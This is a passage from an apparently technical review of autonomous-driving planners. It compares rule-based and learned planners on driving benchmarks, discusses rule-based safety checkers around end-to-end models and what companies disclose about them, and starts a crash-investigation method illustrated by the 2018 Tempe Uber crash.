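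One test did use noisy objects, and Urban Driver's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.64 on a scale of 0 to 1. The noise changed the objects' sizes and positions but did not remove or add any, so the test did not cover misses or ghosts. It also did not include a rule-based planner.

### More realistic traffic

When nuPlan's traffic reacts, IDM drives the other vehicles too. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that this may give an unfair advantage to a planner that uses the same formula. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *nuPlan-R*, where a learned traffic model controls the vehicles that interact most with the car:

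| Planner | Random set, IDM traffic | Random set, learned traffic | Hard set, IDM traffic | Hard set, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Replay of the human driver | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The last row is good evidence that the new traffic is more realistic. The human driver's actual path should score well, but it scored below PDM-Closed among IDM vehicles. With learned traffic, the learned planner leads by about eight points on the hard set, while PDM-Closed still leads by two points on the random set.

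The hard set exaggerates the weakness of rule-based planners because its makers chose scenarios that PDM-Closed handles badly. *RAD-LAD* (2026) attributes part of that weakness to PDM-Closed's fixed design and presents a rule-based planner that replans its route and clearly outperforms PDM-Closed. The learned traffic may also favour learned planners, since both imitate recorded human driving.

### Combining both kinds of planner

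*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) runs PDM-Closed alongside FlowDrive*, a learned planner whose output is partly processed by rules. At each step, a shared checker rejects any proposal that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, and a scoring formula picks the best remaining proposal. If the checker rejects both planners' proposals, the car brakes at 8 m/s². This happened in only 0.12 per cent of steps, because one planner usually had a safe proposal when the other did not.

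Mosaic scored 94.2 with reacting traffic and 95.6 with replayed traffic, higher than either planner alone. On interPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenarios such as crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians, it scored 54.1, compared with 44.1 for the better of its two planners. Tests with parts of the system removed make it possible to separate the effect of the checker from that of combining planners:

| Configuration | Score, reacting traffic | At-fault collisions in 1,118 scenarios |
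|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its original check | 92.2 | 25 |
| FlowDrive* with its original check | 93.0 | 25 |
| Both planners, no checker | 92.8 | 40 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared checker | 92.4 | 17 |
| FlowDrive* with the shared checker | 93.4 | 15 |
| Both with the shared checker (Mosaic) | 94.2 | 16 |

The checker prevents the collisions, and choosing between two planners mainly improves the rest of the driving. The shared checker works at all speeds and brakes at 8 m/s², whereas the original checks worked only below 5 m/s and braked at about half that rate. Le Large and colleagues did not test these two changes separately. Counting only at-fault collisions may leave out cases where another driver hits the braking car from behind.

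They inspected the 16 remaining collisions. Five involved ghost objects or unstable detections in the scene data that nuPlan treats as true, and another five started in situations where no planner could have avoided a collision. Four came from perception noise or from the assumption that other vehicles keep a constant velocity. In the last two, the other vehicle caused the crash. Perception errors thus account for a good part of the remaining collisions, even on a benchmark designed to exclude such errors.

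### Textbook planners on UniAD's perception

Testing a planner on learned perception in closed loop requires a simulator that produces camera images. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) built one, *NeuroNCAP*, and found that two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, often crashed into cars that they had perceived accurately. For comparison, they fed each model's detections to a simple rule that brakes if an object in the car's path is less than two seconds away. According to *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), in tests with stationary cars this rule scored 4.72 out of 5 on UniAD's detections and 4.82 on VAD's.

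However, a braking rule cannot drive a whole route. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tests sixteen complete planners on UniAD's perception. UniAD, published in 2023, tracks objects, maps the road and forecasts movements before a learned planner chooses the path. The study keeps the first three steps running unchanged and replaces only the final plan.

The new planners received UniAD's detected objects, its forecasts for the next six seconds, its estimate of the drivable area, the car's own motion and a command such as "turn left". They had no map. Like UniAD's planner, they sent six positions at half-second intervals to the same controller.

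Each of the sixteen planners combines one of four ways to find a path with one of four ways to drive along it. The simplest path is a reference line that follows the road and ignores obstacles. A* searches a grid for a way around stationary obstacles. Hybrid A* does the same but considers only curves that the car can drive, and RRT* builds a path from random samples.

The lattice method follows the path by sampling many smooth trajectories and choosing the best-scoring one without a collision. The optimization method adjusts steering and acceleration over the next three seconds, starting from several initial guesses. A distance–time search keeps the path fixed and looks for a suitable speed at each point. The dynamic window method tests the arcs that the car could drive next and discards any that leave too little room to stop. All four compare the car's planned position at each moment with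 the positions UniAD forecasts for the other vehicles.

The test used HUGSIM, a simulator by Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) that rebuilds recorded drives in three dimensions, so it can render realistic camera images even where the recording car never went. It inserts extra cars, some of which steer toward the vehicle under test. The driving score, out of 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average score for comfort, avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping enough time to collision.

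UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 over 436 scenarios. The textbook planners scored:

| Path | Lattice | Optimization | Distance–time search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A* | 35.1 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine of the sixteen planners beat UniAD's planner. Luck is unlikely to explain the best planner's gain, even though picking the best of sixteen favours lucky results. The gain is about seven times its standard error, the second-best planner is close behind, and Look did not tune any of the planners on HUGSIM. However, the scenarios are variants of a limited set of scenes, so the real uncertainty is larger than the standard error of 1.4 points.

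All sixteen planners, including the seven with lower scores, collided less often per step than UniAD's planner. Most lost points because they drove slowly and covered less of the route, so the driving score is a poor measure of safety alone. But the collision rate per step favors slow planners, because they take more steps to cover the same distance.

### Where the rules helped

The best planner, hybrid A* with optimization, gained most with standing and oncoming cars:

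| Inserted car | Gain (± standard error) | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | +18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Oncoming | +17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossing | +15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Same direction | +10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| None | +8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steering at the vehicle | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. In one example, the car was 20 metres ahead. UniAD's planner drove into it after four seconds, while the textbook planner passed it on the left.

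The textbook planner also started more slowly, reaching 2.2 m/s after one second, compared with 3.5 m/s for the other planner. Caution alone does not explain its advantage, because its largest gain, 14.6 points, came where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed, and it gained only 4 points where it was much slower.

The textbook planner did no better than UniAD's planner against cars that steered at the vehicle, because it checked its path against UniAD's forecasts, which missed the turn. In the worst cases, UniAD's planner escaped only because it was faster and had already passed. The textbook planner also left the route more often in turns, where UniAD's estimate of the road often missed the branch the vehicle had to take.

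Look also ran the planners on nuPlan's true scenes, where the ranking was different. With replayed traffic, the lattice method on the mapped route scored 90.0 and hybrid A* with optimization scored 81.6. The benchmarks also differ in their rules, so the change in ranking doesn't by itself show that hybrid A* copes better with perception errors. A planner that swerves into the oncoming lane to avoid an obstacle loses points for it on nuPlan but not on HUGSIM.

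On the hard set with reacting traffic, the lattice planner scored 79.3, ahead of PDM-Closed. Look's abstract gives PDM-Closed's score as 76.1, but its results table gives 75.2. The table matches nuPlan-R's score for PDM-Closed, and nuPlan-R lists 76.07 for a related planner, PDM-Hybrid.

Some newer learned models drive better than any of the sixteen. WA-JEPA scored 44.9 on the same HUGSIM scenarios. TerraTransfer++ scored 54.7 and DriveZero-Scale 48.7 on other versions of the test, though UniAD's score varies from 25.7 to 34.5 across versions. These models use their own perception, which nobody has yet tested with the textbook planners. Look's result therefore shows that UniAD's planner failed to use some of the information it had, but it doesn't show that rules drive better than learning in general.

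### Perception or planner?

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. The textbook planner completed the route in 31 of them, and Look attributes these crashes to UniAD's planner. Both planners hit a car in another 131, and the cause of those crashes remains unknown. In the other 20, the textbook planner neither hit a car nor finished the route.

Even the 31 are slightly less certain than they seem. Both planners used the same perception network, but it received different images once their paths diverged. The textbook planner may sometimes have succeeded because UniAD could detect the other car better from where the planner had driven, or because the planner's slower start left more time for a late detection.

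*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion about another end-to-end model, DiffusionDrive. It concludes that planning is the bottleneck, because the model had detected the other car in 95.9 per cent of its NeuroNCAP collisions. But a car counts as detected if the model found it at least half of the time it was 5 to 35 metres away. The model could still have lost track of the car for long periods or got its speed or forecast wrong, and any of these errors could cause a collision even with a good planner.

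### Designing a fair comparison

Look's experiment needs a counterpart in which the planners receive the simulator's true objects. Testing both planners on both kinds of scene gives four results. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) comes closest to this design, with two learned planners in the CARLA simulator:

| Planner | True objects | Learned perception | Loss from perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | 64.7 | 61.4 | 3.4 |
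| VAD | 48.8 | 44.3 | 4.5 |
| Difference between planners | 16.0 | 17.1 | |

The choice of planner mattered about four times as much as whether the scene was true or perceived. Changes to VAD's output format, training and filtering of uncertain objects raised its score on learned perception to 56.4, a larger gain than it got from using true objects. However, the researchers rebuilt each planner for each kind of input, so the planners could learn to compensate for typical perception errors. A fixed set of rules cannot do that, so perception errors might lower its score more.

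A builder could carry out the comparison in three stages:

1. **Run both planners on the same perception.** Keep the perception network, controller, starting speed and scenarios the same, and tune both planners on the same data.
2. **Give the rule-based planner the true objects.** Repeat every scenario, above all those in which both planners crashed. Leave the road information unchanged at first, because a perfect map would help the planner for a different reason.
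3. **Give the learned planner the true objects too.** This is difficult with UniAD, whose planner reads the network's internal features instead of a list of objects. A learned planner that accepts such a list can take both inputs without retraining.

The second stage would resolve many of Look's 131 unexplained crashes, especially if the builder adds a run in which the planner also knows how the other cars will move:

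| Perceived objects | True objects | True objects and movements | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | No crash | No crash | Perception |
| Crash | Crash | No crash | Forecast |
| Crash | Crash | Crash | Planner, or an unavoidable crash |

If another car steers at the self-driving vehicle, its path depends on what the vehicle does, so the simulator has to provide the rule that the other car follows. A search program given the full scene can identify unavoidable crashes by checking whether any possible manoeuvre would have prevented them.

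The simulator can also distort the result. In *RECAST* (2026), the same planner had different outcomes depending on how the simulator drew the other cars, so a comparison needs to give both planners the same images whenever they are in the same position. *AETHER* (2026) finds that tests with replayed traffic systematically count collisions against the planner that it did not cause, because recorded cars cannot react when the planner's car leaves the path it took in the recording.

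Comparing the accuracy of two detectors does not show which one leads to safer decisions; that requires running the planner. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) gave PDM-Closed the output of a detector at low and at high image resolution. On nuPlan, the higher resolution changed the safety of the planner's decision in 45 of 1,440 moments and made it worse in 20 of those 45. On a second benchmark, NAVSIM, it made 62 per cent of the affected decisions worse. In their tests with a simpler braking controller, the higher resolution revealed missed objects but also produced new false detections, which often caused needless braking.

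Those tests scored single decisions. In a further test, the researchers let nuPlan drives continue for eight seconds. The choice of resolution changed how safe the outcome was in 70 of these runs. The single-decision score matched the direction of that change in only 57 per cent of them, which is not clearly better than chance. A builder who wants to know whether a perception error caused a crash therefore has to let the drive continue. Starting both planners from the same recorded moment, a few seconds before the crash, keeps their perceived scenes similar for as long as possible.

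## Putting a rule-based check around an end-to-end driving model

UniAD, the end-to-end model in Look's experiments, reports the objects around the car, so a textbook planner could replace its final step. Many newer models have no such output. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) introduces DrivoR, which condenses four camera images into 64 short lists of numbers and plans a path directly from them. A distance rule needs the position in metres of an object such as a van, and none of those lists gives it.

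### Why developers merged the modules

Waymo's early software used many separate models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of the company's onboard software, calls such designs "modular spaghetti" that becomes impossible to maintain at scale. Waymo now uses a few large models. Training, rather than engineers, now determines which details these models use, and they improve with more data and computing power, as language models do.

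Tesla replaced its separate perception and planning modules with a single network that takes in camera video and outputs steering and acceleration. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explained why in a 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. He called the interface between perception and planning "ill-defined" and said it can lose critical information, including how uncertain the perception output is.

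Engineers also struggle to write down what people want from a driver. Elluswamy gives the example of a large puddle on a two-way road. Avoiding it means entering the oncoming lane, which is usually a bad idea but is better than driving through the puddle when the view is clear and nobody is coming. Engineers would have to put a number on each of those considerations in advance, for every such situation.

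He also showed a highway drive in which the car ahead spun towards a barrier. The Tesla was braking at about 4 m/s² before that car hit the barrier and bounced back into its lane. A planner that assumes other cars keep a constant speed and direction, as PDM-Closed does, would not have predicted a need to brake so early. Tesla chose these videos, so they show what the network can do but not how reliably.

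The term "end-to-end" covers several designs. Yoshida, in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, distinguishes "monolithic" models, which developers train in one piece, from "modular" ones, made of smaller networks that they train together. Waymo's model is closer to the modular kind. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), training adjusts all the parts together, but the model still outputs objects and a road layout, partly so that other software can check its driving decisions. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the two companies' systems differ less than most people assume. However, whether the model outputs objects matters a great deal for a safety layer.

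### Where the checker gets its scene

The scene can come from three places, or the developer can use the rules only during training:

| Source of the scene | What the check can guarantee | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A separate perception system | The path obeys the rules in a scene that the driving model did not produce | Both systems miss the same object, or the second reports a ghost |
| The driving model's own object outputs | The path obeys the rules in the scene that the model reports | The check misses whatever the model misses |
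| Lidar or radar measurements | No obstacle above a certain size is on the path within a certain distance | Bad weather, crossing traffic, anything that depends on meaning |
| None, because the rules only shape training | Nothing about any particular path | The learned estimate is wrong in an unfamiliar scene |

A rule-based checker has to estimate the car's path between the positions the driving model outputs. UniAD outputs positions half a second apart, which is 7.5 metres at 15 m/s. That is longer than most cars, so checking only the listed positions could miss an obstacle between two of them.

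### A second perception system or the model's own objects

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that works, without retraining, with any driving model "that exposes its scene signals". Each of its five rules sets one limit on throttle, brake or steering. The rules for following distance come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The guard raised task success by 15 per cent.

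The cornering rule comes from the bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. If L is the distance between the wheels, v the speed and a the strongest sideways acceleration allowed, the steering angle δ has to satisfy:

> tan δ ≤ aL / v²

With a wheelbase of L = 2.8 m and a maximum lateral acceleration of a = 4 m/s², the steering angle limit is about 6.4 degrees at 10 m/s and 1 degree at 25 m/s. This rule depends on the car's speed and an assumption about grip. It does not use detected objects, so it works just as well when perception has missed everything on the road.

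The distance rules do need objects, and a guard that takes them from the driving model can correct only the model's bad decisions, not its misses. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a model plans a dangerous path past a stopped van once in 100,000 encounters. In half of these cases it has missed the van, and in the other half it has detected the van and planned badly. A separate perception system misses the van once in 1,000 encounters:

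| Scene used by the checker | Dangerous paths that get through |
|---|---|
| No checker | 1 in 100,000 encounters |
| The model's own objects | 1 in 200,000 |
| Separate perception that also misses a fifth of the vans the model misses | 1 in 1 million |
| Separate perception with fully independent misses | 1 in 100 million |

A rule-based check that uses the driving model's own detected objects halves the danger, while one that uses a separate perception system reduces it by a factor of ten, even when the two systems miss many of the same objects. The actual split between danger caused by missed objects and danger caused by bad planning is unknown, as it was for most of UniAD's simulated crashes.

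A separate perception system adds cost and sometimes reports obstacles that aren't there. The checker has to brake for these too, because ignoring obstacles that only the second system reports would remove the benefit of having it.

Object outputs can also disappear as developers improve a model. In Tesla's network they are auxiliary. Elluswamy said that the car no longer performs explicit perception and that only the control commands matter for driving. DrivoR's training used no labelled three-dimensional objects. A builder who relies on a model's object outputs should therefore measure their accuracy again after every retraining, even if the driving has improved.

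### Checking the path against lidar or radar

A geometric check needs only the path from the driving model. The checker moves the car's outline along the path and tests whether any measured points fall inside the outline. This suits a monolithic model, which may output nothing else to check. The check gives the same guarantee as Perception Simplex, with the same limits on speed, weather and moving obstacles.

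Certified Control is harder to fit around an end-to-end model, because it requires the main controller to select the lidar points that prove the road is clear, and an end-to-end model doesn't output them. A separate program could select the points instead without weakening the guarantee.

A geometric check needs lidar or radar to measure distance directly. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, so a check on them would have to estimate distance from images, in practice with another neural network. That network may miss the same objects as the driving model. A radar check can keep working in fog too thick for a lidar check.

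### Rules that shape training

DrivoR uses rules to train a network to recognize good paths. One part of the network proposes 64 paths, and another predicts six scores for each, covering collisions, staying on the road, direction of travel, time to collision, progress and comfort. The car follows the path with the highest weighted total.

During training, a program called an oracle calculates the same six scores with explicit rules, using the recorded positions of everything around the car. The training penalty for each score is the cross-entropy:

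> penalty = −[g ln p + (1 − g) ln(1 − p)]

Here g is the oracle's score and p is the network's prediction. If a path would hit a pedestrian, the oracle's no-collision score is 0. A network that predicts 0.9 receives a penalty of 2.3, and one that predicts 0.1 receives about 0.1. Over many examples, the predictions move towards the oracle's scores.

On the road, no oracle supplies the true scene, so the network estimates the rule's output from camera images. The car acts on this estimate without ever evaluating the rule itself. The estimate can be wrong because the cameras did not show a pedestrian or because the network learned the rule badly for that kind of scene. Applying the written rule to a perceived scene can fail only in the first way.

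Kirby and colleagues found that partly separating the driver from the scorer helps even inside one network. DrivoR's driving score on validation data was 84.7 out of 100 when the same decoder proposed and scored the paths. The score rose to 90.0 when a second decoder did the scoring, received only the finished path from the first, and could not influence how the first learned to propose paths. The proposing decoder focused on the front camera even in left turns, while the scoring decoder used the side and rear views more.

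However, both decoders read the same 64 lists of numbers. If the condensing step has discarded the information about the pedestrian, neither decoder can recover it. A checker that uses the driving model's own objects has the same weakness.

A developer can change the weights without retraining, for example to make the car more cautious. The car then avoids more of the paths that the network rates as risky, but it can still take a dangerous path that the network rates as safe.

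The best version of DrivoR scored 94.6 on the NAVSIM benchmark, close to the human drivers' 94.8. But its no-collision score was 99.1, so one or two of every hundred paths it chose still led to a collision that was the car's fault. That error rate is far too high for the model to replace a rule-based check.

Other developers also use models that score candidate paths. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) trains a network without human demonstrations to predict rule-based scores for every path in a fixed set. *PlanWAM* (2026) predicts six scores for each of 64 paths, using the scene's recent history and a forecast of the scene.

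### Turning risk into training labels

DRiF, by Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, uses rules even more indirectly. Its network learns a map of the surroundings in which higher numbers mean greater danger to the car. Risk has no true value that anyone could measure, so the training data contain only comparisons between places:

1. **Pick places.** For each moment of a simulated drive, a program picks 300 points on the map. Half are near the paths of the car and other road users, and half are random points on lanes the car can reach.
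2. **Classify them.** The most serious class is a place where the car and another road user would be at the same time. Next comes a place where their paths cross at different times, and then a place that another road user will occupy.
3. **Compare pairs.** The point in the more serious class gets the label "riskier". Within a class, a rule-based score decides, and the program ignores near-ties.
4. **Train on the order.** The penalty for a pair is max(0, γ − (r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ is the network's value for the riskier point, r₂ its value for the safer one, and γ the margin it should keep between them.

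With a margin of 1, a network that scores the riskier point 0.4 and the safer one 0.7 has the order wrong and gets a penalty of 1.3. If it scores them 2.0 and 0.7, the penalty is zero. Training on order gave a driving score of 88.8 on the CARLA-based benchmark Bench2Drive, compared with 85.4 for training on the rules' own numbers.

With four successive frames as input, DRiF collided on 35 of 220 routes, compared with 50 for the strongest earlier model. Tian and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but with a single frame DRiF did worse, colliding on 56 routes compared with 45 for the earlier model. The weaker single-frame result may reflect a real limitation, because the risk labels depend on where other vehicles are going, which one image hardly shows. Differences of this size may also be partly due to chance.

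One comparison in the DRiF paper seems to exaggerate the value of the risk labels. Without them, DRiF's driving score fell to 62.4, far below the 85.7 of the earlier model, which never had them. This is probably because DRiF's second training stage drops the tasks that teach the network about objects, so removing the risk labels as well leaves only the recorded driving to teach it about moving traffic.

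On the road, DRiF resembles a checker even less than DrivoR does. It runs without the program that made its labels, and its risk map affects the path only through features that the map and the planner share, so the planner can still choose a path through a region that the map marks as dangerous.

A model trained with rules can also be checked with rules. A builder could add a checker, with its own representation of the scene, that tests DrivoR's 64 candidate paths in ranked order until one passes. The car would then need emergency braking only if all 64 failed.

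### What the companies disclose

The five companies' public descriptions differ mainly in whether a separate check exists and what scene it uses:

| Company | Most recent description | Separate check | Scene for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | August 2026 | Yes, "AI-based" | Not disclosed, but probably in part the driving model's |
| NVIDIA | June 2026 | Yes, rule-based | Its own perception; overlap with the driving model not disclosed |
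| Mobileye | May 2026 | Yes, RSS | Separate camera and lidar–radar systems |
| Tesla | June 2026 | None described | None described |
| Wayve | February 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

In the August post, Waymo describes a separate system that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. The system acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo says this system uses techniques such as reinforcement learning (learning from rewards and penalties) and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

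Some of these checks could be ordinary code. A cornering limit takes one line of code, whereas deciding whether a path respects a police officer's hand signals probably takes a learned model. Waymo does not disclose which checks are learned, how often the layer rejects a path or what the car does next. If a network decides whether a path breaks a limit, there is no proof that its decision is correct, even if the limit itself is exact.

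Waymo calls the layer independent, but its 2025 post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the same model that generates the paths, and gives safety validation as a reason for producing objects. The layer may therefore be independent of the part that chooses the path but still depend on the part that perceives the road. If so, it has the same weakness as any checker that uses the driving model's own objects.

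Alpamayo is NVIDIA's family of open driving models, which produce a written chain of reasoning as well as a path. At the January 2026 launch, NVIDIA presented them as teacher models from which developers would derive smaller ones, not as software to run in the car. An undated product page now places Alpamayo in the car's end-to-end stack, alongside what NVIDIA calls a safety-certified perception and planning stack. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* (2026) describes the safety-certified stack as a parallel classical stack.

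In June 2026, NVIDIA described the checks in Halos, its safety system, as "deterministic, rule-based functions" with their own perception and automatic emergency braking. This is the clearest published example of a checker with its own perception system. But "deterministic" means only that the same input always gives the same output, so a deterministic neural network can still miss a pedestrian.

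NVIDIA says the underlying operating system meets the strictest level of ISO 26262, the standard for failures of electronics and software. That standard does not cover a detector that works as designed but still misses a person, which falls under SOTIF. NVIDIA has not disclosed how the car chooses between the two stacks, or whether they share sensors or parts of their networks.

**Mobileye.** Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a design with separate models for sensing, planning and acting, and says RSS encodes principles "that don't need to be learned". The company has long argued against combining all the sensors into one scene, which *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* calls good for comfort but bad for safety. Mobileye's rules are public, unlike those of the other four, but its claim that perception errors are rare enough still depends on the two subsystems being independent.

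Mobileye also leaves some judgements outside the rules. TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that the company separates a fast safety layer from a slower one that interprets unusual scenes. If a police officer is blocking the lane, the fast layer keeps the car from hitting the officer, while the slower one is meant to work out that the officer wants the car to turn round.

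In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy described two computers in each car, each with a copy of the neural networks, which cross-check each other. If one computer fails, the other can drive. Because copies of the same network tend to make the same mistakes, this protects against broken hardware much better than against a missed pedestrian.

He did not describe a rule layer in either talk, but the cars may still have one. On the question of proof, he said engineers can have the network output objects, road boundaries and explanations in words, and use them to find out what went wrong. This helps with debugging, but it depends on the explanation matching what the network does. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) presents a monitor for this problem that compares a model's planned path with its description of the manoeuvre. The comparison would not reveal an object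 missing from both, even if they matched perfectly.

The British company Wayve has developed end-to-end driving since 2017. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that developers cannot just add data and hope that hallucinations go away, and that the architecture has to be functionally safe. A funding announcement that Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan published in February 2026 mentions a "safety-by-design architecture" and plans for robotaxi trials that year and consumer cars in 2027. Neither source explains what, if anything, checks the network's path.

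### Whether the car needs a separate rule layer

The best argument for a rule layer is that training does very little to correct rare failures. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road. If such a scene makes up one in a million training examples, failing on it every time adds almost nothing to the average error that training reduces. The model can have an excellent overall record and still run over every fallen rider it meets. A distance rule applies to the rider as to any other obstacle, provided that the perception system reports an obstacle there.

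They also argue that more data is a slow remedy. Error typically scales as the amount of data raised to a power of −0.1 or closer to zero. At −0.1, cutting the error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ takes 10⁴⁰ times as much data. But this applies to any large network, including the detectors that supply Mobileye's own rules. One failure they describe is a detector that underrates pedestrians whose heads or legs are hidden, which would also affect an RSS check that relied on this detector. Their remedy is an AI agent that identifies a type of failure and collects or generates many training examples of it. This would help an end-to-end model just as much.

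Shortcut learning is a more specific reason to add a rule-based check. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which documents an open driving model, explains that a car's present speed predicts most of its future speed in ordinary driving. A network can therefore do well in training by simply keeping its speed, and then brake too late when the car ahead slows down. The model's developers reduce this problem by withholding the speed until the network has learned to interpret the images. An RSS check is well suited to catching the remaining cases of late braking, because it compares the gap with the two cars' speeds, regardless of what drivers usually do.

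Some people who favour end-to-end learning also support rule layers. Guan and colleagues note that most public evidence for end-to-end models is benchmark results, not formal guarantees, and they expect practical systems to need something that monitors or limits the planner. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo has not published the comparison, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its head start.

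The argument against a rule layer is that a checker working from a list of boxes brings back the interface that developers removed, and lets a component with less information overrule the driving model. In Elluswamy's puddle example, a rule against entering the oncoming lane would veto the better path. His spinning-car example shows that rules are not enough to drive well, but it is a weaker objection to a rule layer because no distance rule would have stopped the Tesla from braking early. A builder can avoid most harmful vetoes by limiting the layer to collisions and physical limits and leaving the rest to the driving model.

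Needless braking is harder to avoid, and it counts for more as the driving model improves. Suppose a checker brakes hard for nothing once in 1,000 hours, and one in 10,000 of these stops leads to a severe crash. The checker then causes one severe crash every 10 million hours. Suppose it also prevents nine-tenths of the severe crashes that the model would otherwise have:

| Severe crashes without the checker | Prevented per 10 million hours | Caused per 10 million hours |
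|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million hours | 9 | 1 |
| 1 in 9 million hours | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 20 million hours | 0.45 | 1 |

With these invented rates, the checker does more good than harm as long as the model alone would have a severe crash more than once in about 9 million hours. That interval is roughly 70 times the one for human drivers on German motorways, so a reasonably precise checker will be worth having for a long time. A checker that braked needlessly once in 10 hours would start doing more harm than good much sooner, when the model's rate fell to about one severe crash in 90,000 hours. Neither Waymo nor NVIDIA gives the rate of needless interventions in its description, so an outsider cannot tell whether their checkers do more good than harm.

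## Finding the cause of a crash when a safety layer was running

If a car causes a crash while running a safety layer that was proved safe under certain conditions, either one of those conditions failed or the situation lay outside the proof, which narrows the search for the cause. Perception may have been too inaccurate, another road user may have gone beyond the assumed limits, or the car may not have carried out the rule. An investigator can test these explanations separately if the car recorded the description of the scene that its safety layer used.

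### From the log to the cause

The investigation takes four steps:

1. **Recover the perceived scene.** Extract every object that perception reported in the last several seconds, with its label, position, speed and predicted path. If the safety layer has its own perception system, extract that scene too. Keep the software version and parameter values, because the developers may change both soon after the crash.
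2. **Reconstruct the true scene.** People can label the camera and lidar recordings by hand. For anything that the car's own sensors did not register, the investigator needs outside evidence such as road marks, damage and street cameras.
3. **Check the rules on the perceived scene.** Run the safety layer's code on the recorded scene and compare its commands with what the car did. A difference points to a fault in the software, the computer or the brakes.
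4. **Replay the crash with the scene corrected.** Give the same rules the true scene in a simulator. If the crash no longer happens, the perception error was necessary for it.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, with a safe distance of 58.2 metres as in the worked example, and the rear car crashes. Each of these findings would lead to a different cause:

| What the investigator finds | Cause |
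|---|---|
| The log has a gap of 60.5 metres, but the true gap was 55 | Perception error |
| The logged and true gaps are both 45 metres. The checker accepted this because someone had set the response time to 0.1 seconds, although the car takes 0.5 | Rule error |
| Both gaps are 60 metres, but the front car braked at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 | Wrong assumption about others |
| Both gaps are 70 metres, but a pallet fell off the front car | No rule covered the situation |

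Many crashes have more than one cause. If a crash needed both a perception error and a bad rule, correcting either one prevents it in the replay. If either fault was enough by itself, the crash still happens until the investigator corrects both. With four suspected faults, there are 16 combinations to replay.

Look's planner swap worked the same way, but in a simulator that could repeat each scenario. After a real crash, nobody knows exactly how the other people would have moved if the car had behaved differently, so the replay has to cover a range of plausible reactions.

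### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator known as the NTSB, had Uber play back the recorded data and drew up a timeline:

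| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continues at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
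| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 63 km/h |

The perception system first detected the woman at about 107 metres and tracked her until the crash, but its label for her kept changing and was never "pedestrian".

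The changing label was so harmful because, after each change, the code that used it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated the object as new. The code also treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It could predict that a person would cross away from a crosswalk only from their measured movement, and only while perception consistently labelled them as a pedestrian.

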